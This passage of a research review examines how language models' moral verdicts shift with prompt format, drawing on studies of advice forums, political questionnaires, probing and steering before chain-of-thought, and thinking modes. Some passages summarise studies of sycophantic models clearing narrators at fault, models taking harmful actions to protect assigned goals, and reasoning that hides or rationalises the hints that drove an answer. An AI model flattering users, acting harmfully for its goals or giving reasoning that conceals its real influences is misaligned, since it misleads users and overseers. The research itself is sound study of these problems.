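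It isn't clear which model did the sorting. A note to the results names a Gemini classifier, while the appendix on the accuracy check names GPT-4.1-mini. If these are two different classifiers, the check doesn't directly apply to the 55% figure.

Two people labelled 59 replies for that check and chose the same category for 67.8% of them. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was just under 0.6. The classifier agreed less with each rater, matching one on 47.5% of the replies and the other on 55.9%. At that level of accuracy, a model whose verdicts never changed could still appear to change them about half the time. The 59 replies may have been harder to classify than average, but with five categories, we can't tell how much of the 55% is classifier error.

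The classifier also overcounted replies without a verdict. It put 40% of the checked replies in that category, while the human raters put 15 to 19% there. The study's figure of 21% for bare-story replies without a verdict is therefore probably too high.

The evidence for the drop in blame is stronger. Even if all of that 21% had really blamed the narrator, the total would have been about 30%, still below the 38.2% under the standard prompt. The classifier also agreed more closely with human raters when it sorted replies only by whether they blamed the narrator at all, with a kappa of 0.79 to 0.90, compared with 0.35 to 0.45 for five categories.

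By this simpler measure, the bare-story format moved 775 verdicts from blaming the narrator to clearing the narrator, and only 100 the other way. Random classifier errors would not usually be so one-sided. The other two formats, which needed no classifier, together moved 940 verdicts toward clearing the narrator and 295 toward blame. Some of this shift could come from chance if the researchers chose the sample partly by its verdict-first labels. But repeating the standard prompt moved verdicts almost equally in both directions, with 20 toward clearing the narrator and 15 toward blame.

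So sorting error may explain much of the 55%, but probably not most of the fall in blame. Researchers could measure it more directly by removing the labels from the verdict-first replies and running the classifier on the explanations alone. Every mismatch between the classifier's verdict and the one the model stated would count as a sorting error.

### Advising is not judging

A model that gives advice without blaming anyone may not have changed its judgment. A good friend might think the narrator was wrong about the tea and still choose to talk about what to do next. On this view, the two formats measure different tasks, so their results don't contradict each other.

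That defense works less well for these posts than for most requests for advice, because the posts normally ask for a verdict explicitly, with the question "Am I the asshole?", and lack only the list of labels. The researchers found that the models still tended to respond with support and practical suggestions. They conclude that the "moral judge" seen under the standard prompt comes from the prompt's structure and is not the models' default behavior.

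The experiment can't show whether the models withheld a judgment or reached a different one. It would help to follow the advice with a question about who was at fault. If the model then blamed the narrator as often as it does under the standard prompt, it had tactfully withheld that judgment from its advice.

Tact can still mislead the person who asked. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) took 2,000 posts from the same forum on which the community had voted that the narrator was in the wrong. On average, the models said the narrator was not at fault in 51% of these cases. The forum's voters aren't a perfect standard, but in those cases the models explicitly cleared the narrator rather than just leaving blame unmentioned.

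How the task is posed also matters outside everyday advice. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) presented the same conflicts as a forced choice and as a situation where the model could act by calling a software tool. The models took the harmful option more often when they could act than when they only stated a choice.

In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) avoided most of the sorting problem by asking a narrower question. Their simulated user describes a dilemma, gives one reason for a proposed action and one against it, and asks, "So what do I do?" The models, which included GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, could reply in any form. Another model then scored each reply from −1 ("definitely do not do it") to 1 ("definitely do it"), with "it depends" among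 the possible scores. Its scores exactly matched human raters' scores 86% of the time, while the human raters matched each other 94% of the time. Scoring advice about one action is apparently much easier than dividing blame among several people.

The advice was still unstable. Swapping the order of the two reasons reversed the recommendation in 13 to 22% of cases, depending on the model, mostly in favor of whichever reason came last. Presenting the reasons in separate messages instead of one changed the outcome in 10 to 24% of cases. Order had a significant effect only when the reasons came in separate messages, as they often would in a real conversation. Free text and a fairly accurate classifier therefore don't guarantee a stable judgment.

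### What reasoning models did

The Reddit study tested whether the order of label and explanation matters less when a model reasons before answering. It used o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B, with the three formats that require a label. These reasoning models changed 19.4% of their verdicts between formats, not much less than the ordinary models did.

The fairest comparisons are between versions of the same underlying model with and without reasoning. Claude gave the same verdict in all three formats for 67.8% of the texts without extended thinking and 69.2% with it. DeepSeek's V3 did so for 58.6% of the texts, and R1, the reasoning version of V3, for 61.3%. OpenAI's o3-mini was much more consistent than GPT-4.1 (78.4% against 58.9%), but the two models differ in more than reasoning, so the cause is unclear.

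Three of the models show their reasoning, and the researchers had another model annotate 9,819 reasoning traces. In 58.3% of them, the model took a side in the first third of its analysis, before weighing both parties' positions. The annotating model found strong checking, such as building the best case for the party later blamed, in only 28.4%. Human labels on a sample of 99 traces agreed fairly well with these annotations. The share of traces with any checking is less certain because the paper gives 45.8% in one place and 85.6% in another.

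Verdicts were less stable on disputes that prompted more checking. They agreed 37.9% of the time when a dispute prompted checking in all three formats, compared with 76.2% when it prompted none. The most likely explanation is that hard disputes cause both the checking and the disagreement. Comparing the models suggests that checking itself does little to make verdicts more or less stable. Strong checking appeared in 50.0% of Claude's traces and 21.5% of R1's, yet the two models' verdicts changed at nearly the same rate (18.3% and 18.7%).

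### The earlier dispute over political questionnaires

Researchers had already argued about required answers in studies of political opinions. These studies usually used the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 statements such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents choose from four degrees of agreement and disagreement, with no neutral option. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found 12 papers that had given the test to language models, ten of which used prompts meant to make the model pick an option.

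Röttger and colleagues removed that pressure by giving ten models the statements and the four options without telling them to choose. Four models never gave a valid answer, and the highest rate of valid answers for any model was 75.8%. Of 100 invalid replies that the researchers read, 95 contained a statement that the model couldn't express an opinion, 63 contained arguments for both sides, and only six were refusals.

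Some ways of forcing an answer worked better than others. Adding "or I will lose my job" made one version of GPT-3.5 comply more often, but it made the Llama 2 models stop complying. The two GPT-4 models gave almost no valid answers under any of the prompts.

The last experiment is the most useful for interpreting the Reddit results, because it changed the answer format while still requiring a decision. Röttger and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B to write texts, such as blog posts, that took a clear stance on each statement. GPT-4 classified the texts as agreeing, disagreeing or neither, and its labels matched human labels on 99 to 100% of a sample of 200, so sorting error was negligible. GPT-3.5 moved from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 of the 62 statements, and Mistral did so on 23. Neither model moved in the opposite direction on any statement.

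A change that always goes in one direction suggests a general bias, either toward agreement in the multiple-choice format or toward disagreement in the essays. It doesn't show which format is closer to the models' real opinion, if they have one. The essays also contradicted each other on some statements, 13 for GPT-3.5 and 10 for Mistral, depending on the kind of text requested. In the multiple-choice format, rewording the question caused contradictions on 23 statements for GPT-3.5 and 14 for Mistral.

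But free-text answers sometimes agree with answers in other formats. When Huang told newer models to decide a dilemma in their own words, the models nearly always committed to a course of action, and their choices correlated strongly with numerical ratings. Röttger and colleagues recommend testing models in the situations where people will use them and limiting conclusions to those situations.

Researchers still use the test, as *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) notes. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends using it on the grounds that its experiments involve millions of responses and long written answers would take too much computation. It also cites evidence that models lean in the same political direction across different questionnaires. Röttger and colleagues' results partly support this. Both models stayed in the same quarter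 of the political map under every rewording, but their positions within it moved by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the map.

### When the list includes a way out

Researchers can also keep the fixed options but add some that don't take a side. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when they compared values. The share of cases in which they did so ranged from 48.2% to 100% across models. In a pilot for *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025), every model chose the "balanced" option every time over a selfish and an altruistic one. The researchers then removed the balanced option because identical answers can't distinguish between models. That is a sensible reason, but the resulting scores only show how models choose when they can't pick a balanced option.

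A neutral answer still contains no proposal. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) added two concrete proposals, a compromise and a reframed alternative, to each of 307 dilemmas. The compromise keeps an important aim from each side. The reframed alternative changes the problem, for example by bringing in a person or institution that the original options ignored. About half of the dilemmas came from film plots, and the rest involved decisions that an AI system might face. Graduate students or graduates wrote the proposals for 164 dilemmas, and GPT-5 wrote them for the other 143. Five people and 15 models then judged every dilemma.

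| Who chose | Left the original pair, human-written alternatives | Left the original pair, GPT-5-written alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60.4% | 62.2% |
| GPT-5 | 45.1% | 90.2% |
| Average of all 15 models | 41.0% | 82.0% |

People chose GPT-5's alternatives about as often as the human-written ones, while models chose GPT-5's alternatives twice as often as the human-written ones. The averages over all 307 dilemmas hide this difference because they happen to be close, with people choosing an alternative over the original pair about 61% of the time and models about 60%. All 15 models chose GPT-5's alternatives more often, so it isn't just GPT-5 favoring its own writing. The two sets belong to different dilemmas, which could explain some of the difference, but then people's choices should probably have differed too. The models may be responding to a writing style they share.

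Two of the four options were alternatives to the original pair, so random choice would pick an alternative half the time. People chose the alternatives modestly more often than that, and models chose the human-written alternatives somewhat less often.

The wording of the prompt also affected the models' choices. The main prompt told models to consider whether an option was ethical, feasible and helpful in resolving the conflict, and the last criterion favors a compromise. When Choi and colleagues tried a neutral prompt on 12 of the models, all 12 chose the alternatives less often. Their average rate fell from about 58% to 49%, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 66.1% to 53.4%.

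These models were choosing from a list someone else had written. In a separate test, Choi and colleagues asked models to write their own alternatives, and evaluators compared these with the human ones. The evaluators preferred the models' alternatives overall. GPT-5's reframed alternatives won 67.7% of their comparisons, and the human ones won 23.7%. GPT-5's and the human writers' reframed alternatives were almost level on whether they would work in practice, at 43.8% and 43.0%.

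## Answers that can be predicted before the reasoning is written

Researchers who study one-word verdicts can reasonably argue that their findings also apply when models reason at length, because a model may settle its verdict before it starts to reason. In that case, the chain of thought would only justify a decision already made, and the same mechanism would produce the verdict with or without the reasoning. The attention heads behind a one-word "acceptable" would then matter for the long answer too.

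Some evidence supports this reply. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) could usually predict a model's final answer from its hidden state just before the reasoning began. A moral task was among those where this worked best.

### A probe at the last token before the reasoning

Cox and colleagues tested five instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on four yes/no tasks. The models judged whether a sentence contained an anachronism, whether a conclusion followed from its premises, whether a sentence about sports was plausible, and whether an everyday action, such as "Keeping things clean", was appropriate. Each prompt included four worked examples, listed "yes" and "no" as options A and B in random order, and ended with "Let's think step by step:". The researchers recorded the hidden state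 at the final colon.

To build the probe, they sorted the hidden states of 500 training questions by the answer the model eventually gave, and subtracted one average from the other:

w = average state before a "yes" − average state before a "no"

For a new question, the probe's score is the cosine similarity between the hidden state and w. A higher score predicts "yes". The probe couldn't succeed by predicting a letter, because the letters were random.

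Prediction is measured by AUC, the chance that a random question whose final answer was "yes" scores higher than a random one whose final answer was "no". Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

The researchers also took 50 correct answers for each model and task and either replaced the reasoning with three dots or had GPT-5 edit it slightly so that it implied the opposite answer. The table gives the range across the five models.

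| Task | AUC before reasoning | Answers changed, reasoning removed | Answers changed, wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate action | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Sports | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logic | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The moral task is close to a best case for one-token readings. The answer was almost perfectly predictable before the models wrote their reasoning, and removing the reasoning changed at most one answer in 50. Letting the models reason changed their accuracy by less than three percentage points, usually for the worse.

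But most of these moral questions are easy. A probe would do well on them even if it detected only how bad an action sounds, because that also decides the answer. The logic task takes more work. Reasoning raised the larger Gemma's accuracy on it from 65.4% to 89.6%, and the probes were much weaker. Cox and colleagues conclude that the models work out those answers while they write.

### Steering the answer and reading the reasons

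A direction that predicts the answer might not affect it, so Cox and colleagues also used w to steer the models. They took questions that a model had answered correctly and pushed its hidden state toward the wrong answer at every token after the prompt. In every model and task, this flipped more answers than pushing the hidden state the same distance in random directions at right angles to w. The difference was largest in the two biggest models.

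The reasoning often changed to suit the new answer. One model had judged "telling on people" inappropriate. When steered toward "yes", it wrote that telling on people is also known as whistleblowing, which is commendable, and that the action is therefore appropriate. In other cases the reasoning stayed correct, but the conclusion didn't follow. A steered model noted that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, then rejected the statement that they were.

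GPT-5-mini sorted the flipped answers by whether the reasoning contained a false statement and whether the conclusion followed. It classified a sample of 200 twice. In the first round, it found that 47 had false statements that supported the conclusion, 40 had true statements that didn't support it, 108 had both faults, and five had neither. Answers with both faults became more common as the steering got stronger, so some of the flips probably came from damaged reasoning.

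Cox and colleagues point out a larger problem with their steering result. They also steered the tokens in which the model states its answer, so the vector may have pushed the model toward writing "yes" at the end without affecting any earlier decision. Stopping the steering just before the final answer would help separate these possibilities.

The researchers repeated the experiment on one model trained specifically to reason, GPT-OSS-20B. The probe was considerably less accurate on every task except anachronisms, and steering flipped barely more answers than random directions did. They suspect that such models determine the answer mostly during the chain of thought. A different steering method might have worked better, but so far the near-perfect moral result has been shown only for small models prompted to reason.

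### Decisions about using a tool

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) found in *Therefore I am. I Think* that two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, decide early whether to call a software tool, such as a weather lookup, or reply without one. A probe on the hidden state before the first reasoning token predicted the decision with an AUC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and test, and above 0.95 in three.

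The probes became less accurate about 5% of the way into the reasoning, then recovered to nearly perfect accuracy by the end. The decision read before the reasoning matched the one read at the end in just over 80% of cases, so the early reading was a good but imperfect guide to the outcome.

The researchers then steered the models toward or away from calling a tool. The table shows what percentage of decisions flipped at the strongest setting on two tool-use tests, When2Call and BFCL.

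| Model | When2Call, away | When2Call, toward | BFCL, away | BFCL, toward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | 49 | 62 | 26 | 53 |
| Qwen3-4B, no reasoning | 18 | 29 | 20 | 27 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, reasoning | 11 | 21 | 58 | 79 |

Esakkiraja and colleagues give the overall range as 7 to 79%. A steering vector from an unrelated true/false task flipped no decisions at all.

In one example, a user says "play baby Shark" and the only available tool sets the volume. The model replies that it can't play songs, but when it is steered, its reasoning leads it to set the volume to 100.

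Two judge models, GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared the steered reasoning with the original. They agreed on the category of 161 flips toward a tool call. In 156 of these, the model had invented facts to support the call or had noticed an obstacle and dismissed it. This is partly to be expected, because a model can hardly justify calling an unsuitable tool without doing one or the other. By contrast, in 61 of the 88 flips away from a tool call on which the judges agreed, the model hedged more or wavered between the options.

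The results for Qwen3-4B also count against the idea that the reasoning has no effect on the decision. On When2Call, steering the model toward a tool call flipped 62% of decisions when it reasoned and 29% when it didn't. If the decision were complete before the reasoning began, writing more text shouldn't make it so much easier to change. The effect probably built up through the text because the researchers steered every reasoning token.

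### Predictable, fixed, or made by the same components

A judge's longtime clerk may be able to predict most of the judge's rulings from the case file. The judge may still decide only while writing the opinion, and might have ruled differently if the writing had exposed a flaw. Even if the judge had decided beforehand, a snap verdict could rest on different considerations than the full opinion.

Three claims about a language model's answer are easy to confuse. The first is that the answer is predictable, meaning that a probe can read it before the reasoning starts. The second is that it is fixed, meaning that it would stay the same however the reasoning went. The third is that the same components produce it with and without reasoning.

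The anachronism task shows that the first two claims are distinct. The probes predicted the answers almost perfectly before the reasoning was written, yet wrong reasoning changed 52 to 78% of them. Wrong reasoning changed fewer of the moral answers, between 10 and 38%.

Of the three claims, the defence of one-token mechanisms depends most on the one about components, but neither probing nor steering tests it. The attention heads that Liga and colleagues located could help produce the hidden state that a probe reads and still contribute little to the verdict the model reaches after five paragraphs of argument.

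### When the written steps change the answer

How much the reasoning matters seems to depend on how hard the question is. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took questions a model had answered correctly in several steps. They put a mistake into one step, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue. The model could ignore the mistake, correct it openly, or follow it to a wrong answer.

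The table shows how often three models followed the mistake, with accuracy on the unaltered questions in brackets. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

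On school math problems, Gemma nearly always reached the right answer despite the mistake, usually without mentioning it. It followed the mistake far more often on harder questions. The kind of mistake explains little of this difference, since changing a number misled Gemma in 3.9% of cases on the school problems and in 64.5% on a harder set of arithmetic problems.

The rates for BIG-Bench Hard are probably too high, because two people who checked a sample found that some answers scored as wrong were right. In the random part of that sample, they found rates of 0% for GSM8K, 15% for MMLU and 24% for BIG-Bench Hard, so the order of the three benchmarks stayed the same.

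DeepSeek's model, which is trained to reason, rarely followed the mistakes. Its answers may still have depended on its reasoning, since a model also uses its reasoning when it notices a mistake and works around it. Jia and Mu found more explicit corrections in this model, though that count depends on how they instructed the judge.

Their test also measures whether a planted step can mislead a model, not whether the model needed its own steps. They define difficulty by accuracy, which has no clear equivalent in a moral dilemma without an agreed answer. If dilemmas behave like hard questions, reasoning should matter most for them and least for obvious wrongs. Cox and colleagues would then have tested their probes on the moral questions most favorable to those probes.

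In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tracked how a model's answer changed as it reasoned. They stopped the model after every sentence and made it answer immediately. Its first answer came before any reasoning, which for multiple-choice questions amounts to a one-token answer. Brief changes of answer were common, so the researchers also made a separate count of changes that lasted for several sentences.

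| Task | Answer never changed, Qwen3-4B | Answer never changed, GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 98.8% | 96.1% |
| Multiple choice | 67.0% | 63.6% |
| Writing a search query | 63.0% | 97.3% |
| Numerical answer | 23.5% | 14.6% |

Datta and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B changed its answer in only 32% of queries, but that average depends heavily on the mix of tasks. The model's final answer usually differed from its immediate answer on numerical problems and nearly always matched it on tool choices. Reasoning may also seldom change the decision whether to call a tool, which Esakkiraja and colleagues studied.

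After Qwen3-4B last changed its answer, it wrote another 760 tokens on average. Much of that text may be explanation after the fact, but it may also be checking that happened to confirm the answer, and the two can't be distinguished with this method.

### Removing the heads while the model reasons

A researcher could test the claim about shared components directly by ablating the ten heads that Liga and colleagues found in an instruction-tuned model. The model would judge the same actions in one word and after several paragraphs of reasoning. In both cases, the researcher would compare the damage with that from ablating ten random heads in the same layers.

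Ablating the heads only during the reasoning would also show whether they shape the argument, while ablating them only at the final answer would show whether they help turn a finished argument into an answer. If ablation weakened the one-word verdicts but not the reasoned ones, the model would have another way to reach its verdict, even if that verdict was predictable beforehand.

The researcher would have to sample many chains of thought for each action, because ablating these heads mostly weakens one-word verdicts without reversing them, and counting only reversals would miss such changes. Suppose removing the heads lowers the share of "acceptable" verdicts from 70% to 55%. With 50 samples in each condition, the standard error of the difference is about 10 percentage points, so a drop of 15 could easily be noise. With 200 samples it is about 5 points, and the drop would be fairly clear.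 A person or second model should also record the argument's conclusion, in case it differs from the final verdict.

No one seems to have published a version of this experiment that uses moral questions. Onami and colleagues silenced neurons in their legal study, but they tested only multiple-choice questions. *Where Paths Split* (2026) looks for attention heads whose activity predicts utilitarian or duty-based reasoning in models such as Llama and Vicuna, and those heads would be worth including in a moral version of the experiment.

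The closest study, *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026), used pictures. It identified heads in Gemma-4-26B that help the model match examples by the relation between objects. The researchers removed these heads and ran the same trials with and without reasoning, collecting 60 judgments in each condition.

| Heads removed | Relational matches, direct answer | Relational matches, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
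| None | 100% | 100% |
| Strongest one | 86.7% | 100% |
| Strongest three | 50% (chance) | 100% |

Without the three heads, the model could only guess when it answered directly, but reasoning restored a perfect score. The heads were therefore necessary only for the direct answer. The experiment was small and used a single model, and the perfect scores could hide some weakening. Still, it shows that a conclusion drawn from one-word answers can be completely wrong for reasoned answers.

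*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) found something similar, though less extreme, for factual knowledge. It searched for the heads and neurons that a model needs to recall one fact in one question format, such as a country's official language in a multiple-choice question. Removing them from one 7-billion-parameter model lowered accuracy on that fact and format by 29 to 89%, and on the same fact in other formats by at most 8%. Models largely recovered the lost accuracy when they reasoned before answering. Reasoning depended more than direct answering on the components for other formats.

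Elhelo and colleagues deliberately searched for components that serve a single format, whereas Liga and colleagues' moral heads affected verdicts under several one-word prompts. The moral heads may therefore carry over to reasoning better than Elhelo and colleagues' components did.

A researcher could also start by looking for attention heads that matter during reasoning. Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, did this for arithmetic word problems in a model with only 0.5 billion parameters. They copied the outputs of heads from points throughout the reasoning into a run that answered directly. Copying one head's output had no meaningful effect, but copying the outputs of a set of heads moved the direct run toward the reasoned answer. Testing heads one at a time might therefore find nothing in moral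 reasoning, even if several heads together affect the answer.

### Inside models as they reason about morality

*Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) tracked the moral reasoning of GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B as they judged 1,200 scenarios in four written steps. The models identified the issue, considered intentions and context, looked at several perspectives, and reached a judgment. For each step, another model divided 100 points among five ethical theories: duty, consequences, virtue and two versions of the social contract.

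The leading theory changed from one step to the next 55 to 58% of the time, and only 16 to 18% of the answers kept the same theory throughout. All three models leaned toward consequences at the third step, possibly because the prompt asked for several perspectives there.

These switches may be smaller than they sound. An even split would give each theory 20 points, and the leading theory typically got 24 to 29 at each step, so a slight change of emphasis can produce a new leader. But the order isn't random. If the leader were drawn at random at each step, it would change from one step to the next 80% of the time, and it would stay the same throughout in less than 1% of cases.

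For the two open-weight models, Huang and colleagues trained probes to predict the division of points from the hidden state at the end of each step. Their error was 17 to 22% lower than that of a baseline that used only the step. The best layer was 63 of 81 in Llama and 17 of 81 in Qwen, but many other layers were nearly as good.

This improvement is modest, and because the probe was applied just after the model wrote the step, it may have picked up the step's wording. The probe also predicted the kind of reason rather than the verdict, so it can't show whether the verdict was settled earlier.

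The researchers also steered both models along a direction that separates answers with one leading theory from answers that switch between theories. Before steering, the consistent answers were correct more often, by 2.8 percentage points in Qwen and 1.3 in Llama. Steering widened this difference to 4.0 points in Qwen and removed it in Llama. Only the steered models ran in a compressed form, so compression may explain part of these small changes.

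Huang and colleagues also tested whether persuasion could change the verdicts. They argued against 40 of the answers by stressing consequences, citing an authority or appealing to emotion. The models reported changing their judgment in 88.3% of cases when their reasoning had switched theories and in 68.3% when it hadn't. Even in the second group the models usually reported a change, so further text could still alter a verdict that a model had reached by the end of its reasoning.

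### Causes that the reasoning leaves out

A model's written reasoning often omits what influenced its answer, so the verdict and reasons in the chain of thought may not be a reliable replacement for one-token readings. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) added hints to test questions. According to Jia and Mu's summary, reasoning models mentioned relying on a hint less than 20% of the time.

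*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found the same problem without hints. As Cox and colleagues describe it, models can lean toward "yes" or "no" on pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", then argue for the answers this bias produces. A model with the yes-no bias that Cheung and colleagues found in moral advice could likewise argue persuasively for whichever action the question's wording led it to choose.

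In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) tested whether hidden states reveal such influences better than the written reasoning does. They asked three models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as "An expert indicates the answer is A", and noted when the hint changed the answer. They kept only cases where the reasoning never mentioned the hint.

A probe applied before the reasoning predicted these changes about as well as GPT-5 nano did after reading all of it, and a probe applied at the end did better. The text might still contain clues that a larger model would find and GPT-5 nano missed. Probes could easily recover the hinted option from the hidden states at the start of the reasoning, hardly at all in the middle, and again near the end. The hint seems to regain influence as the model approaches its answer, although the text never refers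 to it.

Hidden states can also contain a correct answer that does not appear in the written reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) copied hidden states from a chain of thought into a prompt that asked for the answer alone. Some of these states made the model answer correctly even when the original reasoning had ended in a mistake. From these states they computed a direction for each question and turned the last hidden state of the direct prompt toward it. Across 25 tasks, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's direct-answer accuracy from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% for ordinary reasoning.

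The researchers used the correct answers to select the hidden states, and those states came from reasoning the model had already written, so the result doesn't mean that the model knew the answers before it reasoned. Averaging the directions over a task gave no improvement. The same method couldn't settle a moral dilemma, because there would be no agreed answer to use for selecting the states.

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) describe in *State over Tokens* how a text can be necessary for an answer without explaining it. They imagine a person whose memory is wiped every ten seconds solving a problem on a whiteboard. Between wipes, the person can read the board and add one word. The person needs these words to reach the solution, but the words needn't record every calculation and may mean something different to an onlooker. A language model also has only the text so far to work from when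 it produces each new token.

Reasoning can still help explain an answer even when it omits something that influenced that answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2026), cited by Dura and colleagues, argue that a hint can influence the answer through the written reasoning even when the reasoning never mentions it. Suppose a user who asks about reporting a colleague mentions being a nurse, and the model then bases its advice on patient safety. Even if the advice never refers to the user's job, the job could have influenced the verdict by leading the model to argue from patient safety.

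## Reasons that differ behind the same verdict

Two models can recommend the same action for different reasons, and one model can change its reasons but keep its recommendation. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, looked for such changes in five recent models. Each judged 100 scenarios with its thinking mode off and on. The prompt asked for a yes/no judgment, then the ethical framework behind it, then two or three sentences of reasoning.

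### Stable verdicts, changing frameworks

The scenarios ranged from trolley problems to pandemic triage and autonomous weapons. Turning on thinking hardly changed how much the models agreed overall. Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement by chance, was 0.78 without thinking and 0.79 with it.

With thinking off, the five models disagreed on 21 scenarios. When thinking was on, α for these scenarios rose from 0.08 to 0.23, and the average number of model pairs that agreed rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of ten.

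This is weak evidence that reasoning brings models together on hard cases. The 95% interval for the rise in α runs from −0.05 to 0.36, which includes zero. Madur also selected these scenarios because the models had disagreed on them, so a second round of answers would probably show more agreement by chance alone. Chance should also produce some disagreement where the models had agreed, and one model did disagree with the rest in four of the other 79 scenarios.

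The α of 0.08 also makes the disagreement look larger than it is. An average of 5.4 agreeing pairs means exactly one model dissented in 15 of the 21 scenarios. Because the selection excluded every unanimous case, α would have been only about 0.2 even with a single dissenter in each of the 21.

Models named their framework from a list of six, including utilitarian (judging by total consequences) and deontological (judging by duties and rights). The table shows how often thinking changed each model's majority answer.

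| Model | Average thinking tokens | Verdict changed | Framework changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

The framework changed more often than the verdict in every model. Some of this difference is noise, since six framework labels leave more room for variation than two verdicts. When Madur ran the same prompt three times, the framework varied on 4 to 22 scenarios and the verdict on 0 to 7, depending on the model and mode.

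The length of the "thinking" also varied widely across models. Claude's 33 tokens are a sentence or two, while Qwen's 2,639 would fill several pages. Claude's stable verdicts may therefore show only that it thought very little.

### Is a named framework evidence of reasoning?

In the standard trolley problem, pulling a lever diverts a trolley from five workers to one. All five models judged this permissible and called their reasoning utilitarian, but their explanations differed. Gemini mentioned only the number of lives, while GPT-5.5 added that pulling the lever doesn't treat the one worker as a tool for saving the others, at least not as directly as in some versions of the problem.

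That difference matters in the footbridge version, where saving the five means pushing a stranger into the trolley's path. GPT-5.5 judged this impermissible, and Gemini judged it permissible. Neither the verdict nor the label in the lever case would have predicted the split. The written reasons were only weak evidence of it, because DeepSeek and Qwen, like Gemini, had mentioned only the numbers, yet both rejected pushing the stranger.

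Every model except Gemini gave its framework as utilitarian in the lever case and deontological in the footbridge case. A consistent utilitarian would judge both cases alike, since one person dies and five live in each. The models may therefore have chosen the label to fit the verdict, rather than used the framework to reach it. This is more likely because the verdict comes before the framework in the prompt.

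Madur compared the labels with the thinking text by counting terms such as "greatest good" and "dignity". The most common vocabulary matched the label in 90 to 92% of cases for Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen, 58% for GPT-5.5 and 24% for Claude. Claude's figure means little because only 25 of its 286 texts contained any of the terms. The high figures are also weak evidence because the prompt asked for a framework, so a model may write "utilitarian" in its thinking only in preparation for filling in that field.

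Madur concludes that the frameworks models say they use need independent checking. Verdicts read without their reasons can also mislead. With thinking off, DeepSeek approved of theft by an unemployed parent with hungry children and by a parent whose paycheck was late, but not by a professional who simply didn't pay. Madur's measure counts this as an inconsistency between demographic groups, but the professional had no need to steal, so the different verdict may be justified.

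### "Should I?" and "Is it morally permissible?"

Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported in 2025 that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini gave more utilitarian answers to trolley problems than GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering. They saw this as clear evidence that reasoning makes models more utilitarian. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) repeated the experiment with four OpenAI models and several wordings.

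The original prompt named the trolley problem without describing it, asked "Should I pull the lever?" and required a yes-or-no answer. One variation described the situation instead of naming it. Another asked "Is it morally permissible to pull the lever?" The table shows the percentage of "yes" answers. The o3 models, unlike the GPT-4o models, reason before answering.

| Model | Lever, original | Lever, described | Lever, "permissible" | Footbridge, original | Footbridge, described | Footbridge, "permissible" |
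|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 100 | 99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 7 | 0 | 92 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 71 | 53 |
| o3 | 86 | 94 | 97 | 5 | 43 | 9 |

GPT-4o said "yes" to pulling the lever 14% of the time and "no" 17% of the time. The other 69% of its replies were refusals or gave no clear answer. Counting only the "yes" answers would make these non-answers look like moral objections to pulling the lever.

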